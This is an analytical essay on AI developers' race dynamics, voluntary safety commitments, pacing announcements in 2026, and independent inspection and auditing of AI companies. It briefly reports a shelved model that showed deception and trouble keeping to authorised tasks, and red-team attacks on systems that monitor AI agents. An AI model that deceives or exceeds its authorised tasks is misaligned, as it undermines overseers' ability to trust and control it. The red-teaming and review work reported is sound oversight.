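*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which each side thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. A warning that AI is more dangerous than people had thought can then speed up the race, because it makes beating the rival seem more urgent. At least one side must be wrong about whose system would be safer, but it can't easily find out while safety effort stays hidden.

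When the risk is moderate in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival may respond to a slowdown by slowing down too. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader slows down temporarily while the rival keeps racing, and the leader's total payoff is only 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced throughout. The loss depends on the numbers used, but a temporary slowdown can reduce the leader's payoff much less than giving up the race would.

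When all the assumptions hold, a developer may have no duty to stop alone. As with Dietz's condition on collective reasons, there seems little point in a sacrifice that achieves nothing because others won't do their part. The developer still has its other duties, and it can stay in the race while testing its systems, sharing what it learns about safety, and offering to stop if others do. The argument doesn't justify cutting safety effort to keep up, since every cut makes it less true that the rival is the less careful company.

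The individual duty not to endanger people is harder to set aside. Those who judge actions only by their results may accept that a company can impose a risk to prevent a larger one. Others will object that the people at risk never agreed to this, and that the company profits from deciding the risk is justified. On either view, a company that justifies its lead by saying it is more careful than its rivals is asking the public to rely on a claim that only the company can check. It therefore has a particular duty to let outsiders test that claim, even if its rivals refuse to.

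## What AI developers have promised, done and opened to inspection

Outsiders can't easily check how careful an AI developer is, but they can check some of what it has promised. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven companies signed in July, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their systems for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and reporting what the systems can and cannot do. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. How well the companies have kept them is therefore some evidence of how far a public promise alone binds a developer.

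### What companies could show for their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each item with enough evidence. Two team members independently scored all 16 companies and agreed about three quarters of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

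The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80.0 and Google with 76.7, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what their systems can do | 100% |
| Help people identify AI-made sound and images (only companies that make them) | 84% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
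| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with governments | 13% |

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the system. (Wang and colleagues also print an average of 22.9 per cent for protecting weights. That can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which limits the average to about 21.)

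Companies scored well on promises that the public can see them keep and badly on those they would keep in private. Norms that weaken where nobody can check would produce this pattern, but so could the scoring method, even if every company kept every promise in private. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues reply that for every security item, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves. A low score means that the public has no evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it.

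The high scores are also hard to interpret. Every company described what its systems can do, but companies selling a product would do that anyway. Other promises were so vague that a company could earn the point with a modest step. Meta got credit for protecting children for partnering with an organisation called Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

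The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7. In the chemical industry, by contrast, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The forum's members may hold one another to a higher standard, but they are also among the largest and most closely watched companies in the industry, and some promises made little sense for signatories that mostly don't build their own models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and that companies report publicly on what they did to meet them, perhaps six months after signing.

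### Safety policies that loosen when a rival is careless

Many developers have also written their own safety policies. METR's *Updates*, a record of work by a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, names eight of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. The policies have much the same structure. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It then tests its models for these abilities and promises stronger safeguards if a model has them.

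The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

A company that writes its own policy can rewrite it, and usually decides for itself whether it has crossed one of the policy's thresholds. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the third version of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". It finds that the policy's firmest parts are procedural, such as regular risk reports and points at which the chief executive or the board can veto a big advance.

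Some developers' policies have included explicit provisions for rivals who take fewer precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the total risk in that situation.

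These clauses put in writing only the part of conditional cooperation that permits less care. They also make the policy a weaker basis for the predictions Lovett relies on, because a rival who reads such a clause learns that the company might lower its standards if others do. In the company's defence, a safeguard may protect nobody if dangerous users can switch to a rival's system. Requiring the company to announce any change also makes it harder to use mere suspicion of a rival as an excuse for lowering standards.

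A clause could also commit a developer to take more care in response to events at a rival. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses certain work. Other developers then learn of the failure and pause related work too, and they all resume only after taking adequate precautions. One version is completely voluntary and relies on public pressure.

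### Words and acts in 2026

In 2026 developers began to discuss slowing down, in addition to testing and safeguards. In January the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind expressed conditional support for a pause. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, because AI was doing more of the work. That month Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so.

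In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog, points out that they were asking for a way to coordinate later and didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

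On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, but that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

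Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

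| When | What happened | Words or acts | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favour a pause | Words | Yes, on every competitor |
| June | Anthropic expects it would slow or pause | Words | Yes, on others verifiably doing so |
| July | Employees ask for tools to set the pace | Words | Yes, on governments |
| September | Chief executives endorse a slower pace | Words | Largely, on rivals and governments |
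| September | OpenAI shelves a model | Costly act | No |
| September | OpenAI puts off its stock market listing, citing safety work | Costly act | No |
| November | Anthropic delays training and moves staff | Costly acts | No |
| November | Anthropic promises a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | Promise of an act | No |

The most ambitious proposals, such as a pause or a limit on the rate of progress, depended on other people and were not carried out. The steps developers did take were much smaller and didn't depend on anyone else. Nobody in the table made a binding promise to take a specific step once a named rival had taken it.

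Conditional cooperators who don't yet trust one another might behave this way, doing a little alone and offering to do more together. Companies that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much might do the same. Their actions alone aren't always enough to tell the two apart. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model OpenAI shelved showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Those faults are dangerous, but customers would dislike them too, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

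### How much a six-week delay achieves

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei described the training delay as "very substantial". He argued that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's postponement of a training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic continued its other research.

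Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their estimate is not independent support for his. They say the delay would be limited because researchers could continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

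These estimates measure how much the acts help, not how much Anthropic gives up. An act that uses up half a company's lead could be good evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices, even if it barely delays the danger. Rivals deciding whether to trust Anthropic should care about its willingness to make sacrifices, while the public should care more about the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judges the acts by how much they delay the danger. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström had compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After the announcement of the 14-day wait, he said that 85 would have been more accurate.

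Anthropic also may not have given up much. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected a heavy loss. If customers and investors reward restraint, a norm of restraint is easier to sustain. But those rewards also make each act of restraint weaker evidence that a company would hold back when doing so was expensive.

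### Why rivals cannot simply agree

People who want to set up a norm usually discuss it and say what they will do if others join in, but competitors who do this take a legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

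This is only an allegation, but such a suit could discourage the statements that conditional cooperators need. A company that says "We will slow down if you do" assures a rival that restraint won't be wasted, but the statement also sounds like an offer. Delaying its own model unconditionally is legally safer for a company, because it hasn't agreed anything with anyone. The law may therefore help explain why all the acts were unilateral, although distrust between the companies would have had the same effect.

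Amodei accepted in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. These positions are compatible because a company can test its own models more thoroughly without consulting anyone, but a common limit on the speed of AI development requires an agreement or a law. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, people would know they had only been seeking regulation that suited them.

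A norm can also spread by example, without any agreement. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes how this happens in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

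The mechanism is similar to Brennan and Pettit's economy of esteem, except that companies compete for staff as well as for good opinion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice whether or not they care about it, which gives other companies a false idea of its importance. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Recruits can only praise practices they know about, so the mechanism does little to encourage safety work that outsiders can't see.

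### Backing a hidden duty with a visible one

Outsiders cannot see whether developers are meeting their duty to be careful. Developers can support that duty by taking on another that everyone can check, such as admitting independent inspectors. If a company turns inspectors away, its rivals, customers and staff can all find out, so they are unlikely to blame the wrong company in the way that players with faulty records sometimes blamed the wrong player. Inspectors also make carelessness easier to detect, which the example of two developers required.

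A developer's refusal to admit inspectors is informative only if careful developers rarely refuse. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 90 per cent of careful developers admit inspectors but only 40 per cent of careless ones do. A developer that refuses then has about a 14 per cent chance of being careful. If half the careful developers also refused, because they feared for their trade secrets, the chance would be about 45 per cent, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from a refusal. Good protection for trade secrets therefore helps to enforce the norm, because it removes an innocent reason for refusing.

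The first step Amodei proposed in September was a duty of this kind. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step whatever others did, and wrote in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

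According to METR, outside researchers had already found new vulnerabilities at both companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Inspectors can be vulnerable too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

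A company could still admit inspectors but show them very little, or let them check only its procedures, which is all the chemical industry's auditors checked. So a norm of admitting inspectors also has to specify what they may see, whom they may question and who decides what they publish.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what the public could not

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support the company's case on AI that automates research. Part of the case was a survey about how people used the models, and METR thought the small sample and the wording of the questions made it weak evidence of the overall risk.

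Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the company's argument in October. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A third investigation went much deeper. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements and time with its researchers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

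Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase by October 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not see why METR reached its conclusions. Anthropic said this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But it admitted that readers had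 to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The November team saw more than the October reviewers but, unlike them, could not publish everything. Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since rivals who learned how the company had sped up might do the same, and publishing the evidence could have made the race faster. But companies also have a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. A rival deciding whether to slow down cannot check METR's verdict, though it is still better than Anthropic's word alone because METR is not in the race.

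The investigation also revealed that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. Brinsa writes that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

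The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but a factor of 2 was also the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon cross the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. METR's report may have influenced this decision, but no public evidence proves that it did.

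This is only one company's record, and Anthropic chose to let METR in. It shows that a company that takes safety seriously enough to invite inspectors can still describe its own position too favourably, and that inspectors can correct the description within three months. Outsiders have no way of finding out whether companies that have admitted no inspectors have described themselves more or less accurately.

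### Auditors and a law to require them

At present each developer largely decides how much inspectors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these private arrangements with common standards. Auditors would be independent experts with secure access to confidential information, who would check a developer's claims about safety and judge its practices against outside standards. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them.

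Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for all developers of advanced AI. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about anything important.

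The proposal tries to address several weaknesses seen in other industries. Auditors would examine systems that a company uses only internally, since these can cause harm before any release. Their findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which can happen within days in AI. People would have to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers, and a separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It is harder to settle who should pay the auditors, because an auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

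A voluntary audit still leaves out the companies that refuse one. In November Amodei outlined a law that would bind every leading developer. Lifland quotes its main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
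- Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care.

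Anthropic's position on the proposed waiting period suggests how much its restraint depends on its rivals. It will wait 14 days on its own, but supports a wait of 60 to 90 days if everyone has to comply. Its voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept under a common rule. Few companies have quantified this difference so clearly. The difference also supports Hardin's view that people will accept restrictions that apply to everyone even if they would not adopt them alone.

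Lifland supports the tests, the evaluators and the power to block models, but doubts they are enough. The government would have to make contested judgements about each model, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, and thinks making the risk very small would take years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. A law or norm that covers only American companies therefore misses part of the group that has the collective obligation.

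### Whether verification replaces norms

If such a law worked well, developers might not need a norm of being careful. Even a company that cared only about profit would be careful if inspectors were likely enough to catch violations and the penalty was large enough. The public would not need to know what the company's current or future leaders believed. Voluntary restraint is less dependable because a company can abandon it when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

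This argument is strongest where inspectors can establish a fact, such as whether a company waited 14 days before using a new model for research, which they could check from computer records. It is weaker where they must rely on judgement. Anthropic and METR had much the same figures about Anthropic's speed but disagreed about the fairest way to describe them. A rule could require a company to publish its estimate, but it would be hard to write a rule that guaranteed a candid description of an estimate just below a threshold.

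Inspectors also depend on people who behave well without anyone forcing them to. METR got some of its information by interviewing Anthropic's researchers, who could have given guarded answers. Auditors have to report bad news about companies that may hire them again. A body that oversees the auditors would help, but somebody would then have to oversee that body. Each extra layer of supervision only moves this second-order problem, so the arrangement eventually relies on people who do the job honestly because they think they should.

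Until a law exists, the duty to admit inspectors is a norm, and a fairly new one. Anthropic has acted on it, OpenAI's chief executive has promised to, and Amodei says that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In Bicchieri's terms, developers have some reason to believe that others think they ought to admit inspectors, but much less reason to believe that most developers will. Nobody yet knows what would happen to a company that refused. If engineers still joined it and customers still bought from it, companies could ignore the duty whenever they found it inconvenient.

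On balance, the case that verification depends on norms is stronger, but verification also makes it much easier to rely on them. Without inspectors, the public has to hope that every developer's staff hold high standards that no outsider can observe. Inspection lets the public rely more on the honesty of a smaller number of professionals and on companies' willingness to be inspected, which everyone can see. Deliberate deception remains the hardest case because auditors cannot yet rule it out. A company that set out to mislead them might succeed unless one of its employees was willing to tell them the truth.
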